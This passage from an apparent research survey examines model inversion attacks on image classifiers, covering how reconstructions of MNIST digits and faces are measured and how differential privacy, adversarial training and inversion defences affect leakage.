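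The usual reply is that in face recognition a class is one person, so a representative of the class is already a picture of that person. Hitaj and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose photograph is on a victim's phone. The attacker's GAN produces a face that is hard to tell apart from the photograph, though it isn't a copy. If Alice wears glasses or has brown hair, the attacker learns that too. Hitaj and colleagues accept that some people would not call this a violation. Melis and colleagues doubt that a good face classifier could or should hide what Bob looks like. They are more worried by leaks that the task doesn't require, such as when a gender classifier reveals whether the people in Bob's photographs wear glasses.

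Both sides agree on what the attack recovers but disagree about whether it matters. It clearly can matter for Alice, but the reply fails for MNIST because a typical 3 doesn't identify anyone. A classifier that recognises writers by their digits would be a closer counterpart to face recognition.

### What the measures miss

Attack accuracy depends on the evaluation classifier, which can label an image as the target even when it doesn't show the target. Ho and colleagues checked whether using an evaluation classifier with a different architecture from the target classifier would help. They tested one such network, MaxViT, on PPA reconstructions that didn't show the right person. It still labelled 74% of them as the target, compared with 0.2% of ordinary photographs of unrelated people. For another GAN-based attack, on celebrity faces, an evaluation classifier labelled 98% of the failed reconstructions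 as the target and none of the unrelated photographs. Changing the architecture is evidently not enough when the evaluation classifier is trained for the same task on the same private photographs.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) points out that an ordinary evaluation classifier may also make the opposite error and miss visible facial structure if it relies on other features. The proposed check is to score the same saved reconstructions twice, once with a standard network and once with a network trained to resist adversarial examples. Because the images are the same, any difference in the score comes from the evaluation classifiers. The check also requires each classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs, in case one is simply worse at recognising faces.

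Even a perfect test of a reconstruction's class would not show whether it reproduces a training image, because a correct 3 could come from any source. The other common measures seem more relevant because they compare the reconstruction with actual private images, but each has its own limitation.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** catches noise, but a hand-drawn 3 could score well.

Feature distance is measured to the centre of the class, so typical images score better. An exact copy of an unusual training digit, such as a 3 with a flat top, could therefore score worse than a generic 3 that matches no one's handwriting.

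**Pixel error** needs one correct image to compare with. Zhang and colleagues reported it only when the attacker had a blurred or partly covered photograph to restore, because a label alone doesn't identify a particular image. Pixel error can also be large when a reconstruction is only slightly shifted. If the original is a white stroke 20 pixels tall and 2 wide on a black background, a perfect copy placed two pixels too far to the right has 80 wrong pixels, while an all-black image has only 40.

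**Human judgement** tests whether people can read the result. The 13 people in the GAMIN study named the digit they saw, so their answers don't show whether the images match real training images. Aïvodji and colleagues observed that their generator's images did not approach any specific input. Only the average of many outputs approached the class average, as one would expect of a class representative.

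The measures don't always agree either. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker used a photograph with the middle of the face covered to attack VGG16, a face classifier. In the table, higher is better for the first and last rows, and lower is better for the two distances.

| | Simple inversion | Generator without the classifier | GMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity (PSNR) | 18.69 | 25.49 | 27.58 |
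| Distance to the class centre | 1,652 | 1,866 | 1,379 |
| Distance to the nearest training image | 1,871 | 1,773 | 1,414 |
| Attack accuracy | 14% | 34% | 78% |

GMI scores best on all four measures. Simple inversion scores better than the generator alone on distance to the class centre, but worse on the other three. When the attacker had a blurred photograph instead, adding the classifier raised pixel similarity only from 20.78 to 21.97, while attack accuracy rose from 6% to 43%. Pixel error can therefore fail to reflect most of what the classifier contributes.

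### A test with held-out digits

A better test for digits would compare the reconstruction with training images and with images that the classifier never saw:

1. Split the 60,000 MNIST training images at random into halves A and B, with equal numbers of each digit.
2. Train one classifier on A and another on B, with identical settings.
3. Attack both with the same generator, trained on neither half.
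4. For each reconstructed 3, find the closest 3 in A and the closest 3 in B.
5. Count how often the closer of the two comes from the half that the attacked classifier trained on.

The share should be about 50% if the attack recovers only what 3s have in common, and higher if it recovers training images or produces images biased towards them. With 1,000 independent reconstructions, chance alone would rarely move the share by more than about three percentage points.

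The halves must be the same size. MNIST's official training set is six times as large as its test set, so in a comparison of those two sets, the closest image would come from the training set about 86% of the time by chance. The network that measures the distances shouldn't have trained on either half, because its distances may be different for images it trained on. The attack should also cover many random splits, because if a generator draws nearly the same 3 every time, a thousand copies amount to one observation.

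Attacking both classifiers also helps rule out a coincidence of style. A reconstruction might be closer to A just because A happens to contain more digits in the style the generator tends to produce. Reconstructions from the classifier trained on B would then also be closer to A, whereas a real leak would make them closer to B.

For generative inversion on MNIST, the result would probably be close to 50%. Each half contains about 3,000 3s. If a pixel's brightness varies among 3s with a standard deviation of 0.4, the averages of the two halves typically differ at that pixel by only

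$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3000}} \approx 0.01,$$

or 1% of the range from black to white. An attack that recovered the average 3 perfectly would find almost the same image in both classifiers. To make sure that the test can detect a leak at all, one could also run it on the weight-based attack by Haim and colleagues, which did recover identifiable training digits.

The published comparisons do not include images from outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues measured distances only to training images, and Hitaj and colleagues printed only the closest training digit above each generated one.

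### Networks that memorised shuffled labels

In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) asked whether inversion works on a network that has memorised its training images but learned nothing general from them.

The experiment used FaceScrub photographs of 530 celebrities with the labels shuffled, so that each label covered a mixture of unrelated faces. A ResNet-152 network still learned to give 99.6% of the training photographs their assigned labels, but it was right on only 0.1% of new photographs, no better than guessing. Since there was no pattern to learn, the network could only have memorised the training photographs individually.

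They then attacked it with PPA and used the features of a face-recognition network to measure the smallest distance between the reconstruction and any training photograph in the class. They used this distance instead of attack accuracy, which has no clear meaning here because a shuffled class has no identity for an evaluation classifier to recognise.

| Network | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Distance to closest training photograph |
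|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | true | 100% | 95.8% | 0.768 |
| ResNet-152 | shuffled | 99.6% | 0.1% | 1.249 |
| ResNet-18 | true | 100% | 95.0% | 0.781 |
| ResNet-18 | shuffled | 99.4% | 0.1% | 1.251 |

A distance of 1.25 is very poor. When Torp and colleagues attacked a network with one of the stronger defences, the distance was 1.072 and the evaluation classifier accepted only 16% of the faces. The attack did even worse on the shuffled networks, although recovering any one memorised photograph from a class would have given a small distance.

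The attack therefore seems to depend on features that the images under one label share. With the true labels, the network learns features common to many photographs of one person, and a search can follow those features from almost any starting point. A memorised photograph may raise the class score only in a small region around itself, which a search would be unlikely to find. This is a guess, since the experiment didn't map those regions. In the same paper, attacks also succeeded on networks that had seen less than 3% of each photograph's pixels, which is hard to explain if the attack retrieves stored pictures.

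Torp and colleagues conclude that leakage is minimal despite full memorisation. This is too broad, because they tried only one attack on these networks, which works by raising a class score. The weights must still contain enough information to label nearly every training photograph, and an attack on the weights might extract some of it. Shuffling also removes the class features while forcing the network to memorise. The experiment shows that memorisation alone isn't enough for this kind of inversion, but memorisation could still add some detail when class features guide the search.

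Repeating the shuffled-class experiment on MNIST would require a different measure. Each shuffled class would contain about 600 examples of every digit, so any readable digit the generator produced would be close to some training image in the class. The distance to the nearest training image could therefore be small even if the attack had failed completely.

### Differential privacy on MNIST

If inversion recovers class features, hiding individual training images shouldn't stop it. Differential privacy provides a way to check. A training procedure $M$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set $S$ of possible trained models,

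$$P[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\epsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\epsilon$ means that any one record has little effect on which model training produces. The factor $e^{\epsilon}$ is 1.11 at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and about 18 at $\epsilon = 2.9$. The standard method limits the size of each image's gradient during training and adds random noise to the gradients.

| Attack on MNIST | Privacy setting | Result |
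|---|---|---|
| GMI, Zhang and colleagues | $\epsilon$ down to 0.1 | better than the generator alone at every setting |
| GAMIN, Aïvodji and colleagues | $\epsilon = 2.9$ | attack still converged |
| GAN attack, Hitaj and colleagues | 10 or 100 per parameter | clear digits, after slower training |
| GAN attack, Hitaj and colleagues | 0.01 per parameter | no clear digits, and the classifier learned nothing |

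The GMI result has by far the strongest privacy guarantee. Zhang and colleagues found that the attack sometimes improved as privacy got stricter, for example when $\epsilon$ fell from 1 to 0.1. They suggest that a network that can't learn individual images may learn the general features of a class better. That may be true, but their MNIST scores could rest on as few as one image per digit, in which case getting one digit right by chance would raise the accuracy by 20 points. The generator alone is also a weak baseline on MNIST, where it does little better than random guessing. Beating it shows that the private classifier still reveals which shape belongs to which label, as any working classifier must.

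Aïvodji and colleagues attacked a perceptron with one hidden layer. The version trained with differential privacy labelled 89% of the test digits correctly. The surrogate imitated it about as well as it had the non-private version (a fidelity of 0.74 compared with 0.73) and gave 96% of the generated images the requested label, down from 100%. Their overall convergence score, where lower is better, doubled from 0.08 to 0.16, so the noise made some difference. They repeated the survey on the new reconstructions and concluded that differential privacy had not prevented the attack.

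The runs by Hitaj and colleagues provide the weakest evidence about differential privacy, because the settings at which their attack worked gave hardly any privacy. A budget of 10 lets one training record change the probability of an output by a factor of about 22,000, and that budget applied to each shared parameter separately. A participant who shared 1,000 parameters in a round would use up a total budget of 10,000. They acknowledge that such large values offer questionable protection. They also expect the attack to work under better methods with a single-digit $\epsilon$, as long as the classifier learns, but they didn't test this.

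### Why hiding one record leaves the class visible

Suppose the owner publishes nothing except the average of 6,000 training 3s. Replacing one image changes each of the 784 pixels in the average by at most 1/6,000, so the whole average moves by a distance of at most $\sqrt{784}/6000 \approx 0.0047$. To hide that change with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, a standard recipe multiplies this distance by about 4.8 and adds Gaussian noise of that size to every pixel:

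$$0.0047 \times 4.8 \approx 0.023.$$

Noise equal to 2% of the brightness range is barely visible. The published image is still a smudged but clear 3, and nobody can tell whether any particular 3 went into it. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise would be ten times as large, and the picture would be grainy but probably still readable.

To hide the class itself, the owner would have to protect all of the class's images together. Aïvodji and colleagues compare this to concealing the membership of every item in the class at once, and note that doing so would make the classifier less useful. Leaving $\delta$ aside, a guarantee of $\epsilon$ for one record becomes $k\epsilon$ for a group of $k$ records. GMI's private data had about 6,850 images per digit, so even at $\epsilon = 0.1$ per record, the guarantee for a whole digit class is a factor of $e^{685}$, which is too large to rule anything out.

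The same arithmetic suggests that MNIST understates how much differential privacy could protect people in a face classifier. Zhang and colleagues' private face data had about 30 photographs per person, so at $\epsilon = 0.1$ the factor for all of one person's photographs together is $e^{3} \approx 20$. That substantially limits what an attacker could learn about a face, but it limits what the classifier can learn just as much. Zhang and colleagues used MNIST for these experiments because they struggled to train useful face classifiers with differential privacy.

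In collaborative training, the natural group is everything that one participant contributes. Hitaj et al. and Melis et al. agree that a guarantee at that level would limit their attacks. When Melis et al. tried such a guarantee, the joint model failed to converge because their method needs thousands of participants.

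## Which classifiers are easier to invert?

Experiments on digits and faces seem to have opposite results. On MNIST, Hitaj and colleagues could invert perceptrons but not a convolutional network. Aïvodji and colleagues, also using MNIST, found that people recognised fewer reconstructed digits as the target classifiers became deeper and more accurate. On faces, Zhang and colleagues found that GMI worked best against the most sophisticated and accurate networks.

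Another test by Aïvodji and colleagues makes the pattern on digits more surprising. They trained classifiers to sort portraits of members of parliament into six skin types. Softmax regression correctly classified only 33% of new portraits, while a network with one convolutional layer correctly classified 99%. Yet their attack produced clearer outlines from the softmax classifier. They suggest that as a network gets more complex, the link between regions of the image and the chosen class becomes less direct.

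### Why predictive power should help the attacker

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem that links inversion to predictive power. For class $c$, predictive power is the amount by which seeing a real image of the class raises the classifier's log-probability for it:

$$U_f(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid c)}\bigl[\log P_c(x)\bigr] - \log \bar P_c.$$

Here $P_c(x)$ is the probability that classifier $f$ gives to class $c$, and $\bar P_c$ is its average over all images in the prior $p(x)$. An attacker who knows the prior can combine it with the classifier by Bayes' rule:

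$$p_f(x \mid c) = \frac{P_c(x)\,p(x)}{\bar P_c}.$$

This distribution is the best result the attack can achieve. The theorem compares it with the true distribution of the class. If $U_{f_1}(c) \geq U_{f_2}(c)$ for every class, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{f_1}(x \mid c)\bigr) \leq D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_{f_2}(x \mid c)\bigr).$$

In words, the classifier with more predictive power lets the attacker get closer to the private images. The proof is short, because substituting the formula for $p_f$ gives

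$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p_f(x \mid c)\bigr) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(x \mid c)\,\|\,p(x)\bigr) - U_f(c),$$

and the first term on the right is the same for every classifier. (Zhang and colleagues state a more general version, in which the attacker already knows part of the image.)

Suppose an attacker can draw random handwritten digits, with all ten equally common, and keeps each one with a probability equal to the classifier's probability that it is a 3. If the classifier gives every real 3 a probability of 0.8, and the average over all digits is 0.1, then 80% of the digits the attacker keeps are 3s. If it gives every real 3 a probability of 0.99 and the average is still 0.1, then 99% of them are 3s.

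This attacker doesn't use gradients and considers only realistic digits. The theorem therefore describes what someone with a good prior and unlimited search time could learn from a classifier's outputs. It doesn't apply to pixel-space inversion or to the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, whose generator is trained without real images.

### Depth and predictive power

The two sets of results would be compatible if depth hinders a search without a prior and predictive power helps a search with one. Zhang and colleagues' results on faces fit this. Pixel-space inversion scored 0% on all three of their networks, even the better ones, while GMI's accuracy rose from 28% on VGG16 to 46% on face.evoLVe. When the attacker also had a photograph with the middle covered, GMI's scores kept the same order but were much closer together (78%, 80% and 82%), while pixel-space inversion scored 14%, 9% and 12%.

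Those networks differ in design as well as in depth and accuracy. Torp and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between two networks of the same family, with 152 and 18 layers. They attacked both with PPA, as well as versions whose training they had stopped early.

| FaceScrub classifier | Training | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | full | 95.8% | 88.1% |
| ResNet-152 | stopped early | 91.7% | 63.4% |
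| ResNet-18 | full | 95.0% | 90.3% |
| ResNet-18 | stopped early | 89.0% | 62.0% |

Having eight times as many layers made almost no difference, but stopping training early cut attack accuracy by 25 to 28 percentage points. On CelebA, the shallower network was easier to invert (63% against 50%) and also two points more accurate. So with a good generator, depth in itself seems to matter little.

There is much less evidence on digits. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' differential-privacy experiment on perceptrons. The attack sometimes got stronger with more training noise, even though noise normally makes a classifier less accurate. The attack's scores are averages over 640 private digits with the middle covered, so they don't depend on a handful of images.

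Attacking the five MNIST classifiers of Aïvodji and colleagues with a generator trained on letters would directly test whether the lack of a prior explains their results. If it does, the deeper networks should no longer be harder to invert. White-box access would also remove another possible cause, the poor surrogate used in place of the deepest network.

### Adversarial training

A classifier's robustness to adversarial examples may matter more than its depth. The usual way to make a classifier robust is adversarial training, in which the owner minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each training image:

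$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Bigr].$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the permitted changes. For MNIST, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) allowed either a change of up to 0.3 in every pixel or a total change of length up to 1.5. Each training step searches $\Delta$ for the change that makes the loss as large as possible, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image.

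The earlier example shows why this affects the gradient. In that example, the best ordinary classifier relied far more on a faint pattern than on a visible stroke. Suppose an adversary can shift each measurement by up to 0.2. The stroke's average in the positive class falls only from 1 to 0.8, but the faint pattern's average falls from +0.1 to −0.1, so it indicates the wrong class. Adversarial training therefore gives the faint pattern no weight.

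| Classifier | Weights | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (1, 100) | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained | (1, 0) | 84% | 79% |

The robust classifier is less accurate on ordinary images, but its gradient lies entirely along the visible stroke.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable in a similar model, where one feature is right 95% of the time and many others are weak. In that model, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can be right on at most 19% of attacked examples. They also trained ordinary and robust linear classifiers to separate 5s from 7s in MNIST. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while the robust one ignored them. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, the gradients looked like noise after ordinary training but followed the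 edges of the digit after adversarial training.

Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, argue that adversarial training makes gradients clearer by keeping them closer to the image manifold. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found a similar effect with randomized smoothing, another way to make classifiers robust, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, found the reverse effect as well. They trained classifiers to have gradients that make sense to people, and the classifiers became more robust.

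More robustness doesn't always make the gradients clearer, though. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), the gradients of CIFAR-10 classifiers matched the image distribution best at an intermediate level of robustness.

### Inverting robust classifiers without a generator

Pixel-space inversion might work on a robust classifier without a generator if the classifier's gradient follows visible shapes. In 2019, Santurkar and colleagues changed the pixels of an image to raise the score of a chosen class in an adversarially trained network. Kaur and colleagues write that the resulting images "uncannily resemble the target class", whereas the same search on an ordinary network usually gives a grainy version of the starting image.

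*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) used the method to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. The attack started from a plain grey image and raised the raw class score. The ordinary network labelled the image "bird" after 3 steps, while a robust network of the same design took 1,136. The robust network gave clearer pictures, usually of a single animal or vehicle, while the ordinary one gave repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns.

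The final scores help to explain the difference. Training images averaged a "bird" score of 11 on the ordinary network. When Mejia and colleagues tested that network on the robust network's recognisable bird, the score was 21. The ordinary network's own reconstruction, a meaningless pattern, scored 150.

The robust network was also less accurate, at 78.5% compared with 84.9%, but its lower accuracy didn't protect it from inversion. Using a GAN didn't make the attack work on the ordinary networks either. The generator learned to fool the classifier by adding a little noise, and its images mostly reflected the public photographs.

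The pictures that Mejia and colleagues describe as reconstructed training images are better treated as class representatives, because their evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim. The robust network's reconstructions were closer to the nearest training photograph (an average distance of 82 against 97), but they chose that photograph using the target's own features and didn't compare the reconstructions with photographs outside the training set.

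On MNIST, the results depend on the starting image, because a real digit already contains strokes that the search can alter. Tsipras and colleagues started from real test digits and allowed changes with a total length of up to 4, equivalent to turning 16 pixels from black to white. With robust networks, the result often looked like a different digit, while ordinary networks gave a noisy version of the original.

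Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, started from random noise instead. They attacked an adversarially trained network that labels 98.8% of test digits correctly, and 88% when an adversary can change every pixel by 0.3. They adjusted the noise until the network gave "1" a probability of at least 90%, but the resulting images were unrecognisable. The same attack on an ordinary convolutional network also produced unrecognisable images.

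The network's robustness may come from rounding pixels to black or white, which has little to do with digit shapes. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so rounding can undo most changes of 0.3. When Schott and colleagues added rounding to an ordinary convolutional network and trained it in the usual way, its accuracy under such attacks rose from 0% to 64%. The adversarially trained network was also easier to fool by changing a few pixels completely. For half the test digits, changing at most 4 pixels was enough to fool it, compared with at most 9 for the ordinary network.

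This doesn't rule out pixel-space inversion of robust digit classifiers. Schott and colleagues required only 90% confidence, and noise in the starting image can survive the search. Mejia and colleagues got sharper images by starting from a plain image than from a random one. The obvious next test on MNIST is to start from a blank image and attack a network trained against changes of limited total length. Rounding does less to stop those changes.

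Schott and colleagues' own classifier did not give confident labels to noise. It has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model gives the image the highest likelihood. If the likelihood is low under every model, all ten digits get similar probabilities. The generative models supply the prior that ordinary classifiers lack, but they are a poor choice for privacy because an attacker with the parameters could run the model for "3" and get 3s without any inversion.

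### Robustness and leakage on faces

Torp and colleagues tested whether robustness predicts the success of an attack that uses a generator. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly after the worst of four adversarial attacks. Every network scored zero when the attacks could change each pixel by the usual limit of about 8 grey levels out of 255, so they used limits smaller than one grey level.

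Among 18 face classifiers, some undefended and the rest trained with one of three defences against inversion, the more robust ones leaked more. A regression using robust accuracy at three limits and ordinary test accuracy predicted PPA's attack accuracy with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain linear fit gave an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.93.

Torp and colleagues also found that ordinary test accuracy added almost nothing to the prediction. This is weaker evidence against its predictive power than it seems, because the regression already contained much of the same information. At the smallest limit, 0.00001 of the brightness range (about 1/400 of a grey level), robust accuracy was within a few points of ordinary accuracy for most of the networks. Eighteen networks is also a small sample for a regression with four predictors.

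Their experiment with anti-adversarial training is more convincing because it changes the classifier deliberately. For each training photograph, the procedure picks another person's label at random and alters the photograph very slightly to shift the network's output towards that label. It then trains the network to give the altered photograph the wrong person's label while still labelling the original correctly. This pushes the network towards non-robust features. Torp and colleagues trained ten ResNet-152 networks, half of them with this extra objective. Attack accuracy was 6.5% against those networks, compared with 84% against the others.

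In another experiment, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training photograph before training a ResNet-152. The classifier reached 91.0% test accuracy, and PPA scored 59.2% against it. PPA scored 63.4% against the early-stopped network, which was about equally accurate but was trained on complete photographs. So deleting the pixels provided little more protection than the loss of accuracy alone would have.

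The attack may not have recovered the deleted pixels. The selection method kept pixels that were useful for telling people apart, and the generator could already produce complete faces, so the attack needed the classifier only to determine which face to generate.

### Defences under standard and adapted attacks

Among the defences in the table below, MID and BiDO penalise statistical dependence between the images and what the network computes from them. TL-DMI uses the private photographs only to fine-tune part of a network already trained on other data. NegLS, RoLSS and Trap-MID interfere with the gradients an attacker follows. The first two columns of attack accuracies come from Torp and colleagues' July 2026 paper. The last column comes from *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, which the same researchers published in October.

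| Defence, on FaceScrub | ResNet-18, standard attack | ResNet-152, standard attack | ResNet-152, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 97% |
| BiDO | 53% | 78% | 88% |
| RoLSS | 86% | 47% | 63% |
| Trap-MID | 74% | 40% | 87% |
| MID | 71% | 39% | 59% |
| TL-DMI | 24% | 19% | 46% |
| NegLS | 65% | 16% | 69% |

Against the standard attack, only TL-DMI kept attack accuracy below 25% on both networks, and it lowered test accuracy by about four to five percentage points. NegLS looked slightly better on ResNet-152 but gave far less protection on ResNet-18. Some defences can also look strong because they damage the classifier. On CelebA, RoLSS reduced attack accuracy on ResNet-152 to 5% but also reduced test accuracy from 84% to 54%.

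In October the researchers replaced PPA's loss function and made its initial steps ten times as large. On ResNet-152, at least one of the new versions beat the standard attack in 25 of 26 combinations of classifier and dataset. Some of the networks differed slightly from those in July, and NegLS's score under the standard attack was 10.5% this time. The adapted attack raised it to 69.2%, so much of the apparent protection had existed because the standard attack had failed to find the right images.

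Anti-adversarial training was the exception, with attack accuracy staying at 5.8% even though the classifier's test accuracy of 94.1% was almost the same as the undefended network's 94.3%. The theorem suggests that an ideal attacker with a good prior could probably still exploit the classifier's outputs, because the classifier can still recognise real photographs of each person. The gradient-based attacks tried so far may just be bad at doing this.

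### Does the trade-off survive?

The October paper supports the link between robustness and leakage but finds it less exact. When the researchers applied the July formula to a wider set of defences and training methods, the pseudo-$R^2$ dropped from 0.95 to 0.32. They then refitted the regression on the original types of defence and tested it on the others. The pseudo-$R^2$ was 0.60 with the standard attack and evaluation classifier, and 0.74 with the adapted attacks and an adversarially trained evaluation classifier, but the typical error was still about 16 percentage points. Gradient alignment, which Peng and colleagues had proposed as an explanation for vulnerability, did much worse, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.09 on the same kind of test.

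Adversarially trained classifiers are the hardest to judge because the result depends on which classifier is used for evaluation. The first two columns of numbers below give scores for the same images, produced by the standard attack on ResNet-152. The last column gives the smallest distance to a private photograph under any of the attacks, measured by a separate face-recognition network, so lower means a closer match.

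| Target classifier | Ordinary evaluation classifier | Robust evaluation classifier | Distance, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82% | 46% | 0.71 |
| Adversarially trained, weaker | 68% | 93% | 0.76 |
| Adversarially trained, stronger | 43% | 90% | 0.83 |

The robust targets leak far more than the ordinary ones when measured with the robust evaluation classifier, but less when measured with the ordinary one. Each evaluation classifier may give higher scores to images from targets that rely on the same features as it does. The distances agree with the ordinary evaluation classifier on FaceScrub, but on CelebA the more weakly trained robust network gave the closest match. These results don't settle whether adversarial training makes a face classifier leak more to an attacker who uses a generator. The evidence is clearer for pixel-space inversion on CIFAR-10, where the robust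 network gave visibly better pictures.

### Would the same happen with digits?

The regression, the deleted-pixel experiment, the comparison of defences and the adapted attacks all concern faces. Torp and colleagues also tried anti-adversarial training on photographs of dogs, but nobody has repeated any of these results on digits.

Results on MNIST may differ from those on photographs. A network can resist small changes to MNIST pixels by rounding the pixel values, so robust accuracy may be a poor measure of how much it relies on visible strokes. Anti-adversarial training also needs non-robust features, and MNIST may have fewer of them than photographs do.

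The deleted-pixel experiment would be easy to repeat, but its results would be hard to interpret. Keeping 2.2% of an MNIST image leaves 17 of its 784 pixels. If a classifier could identify the digit from those pixels, a generator trained on complete images of handwriting could fill in the rest. The attack would then appear to succeed without recovering anything specific to the private images.
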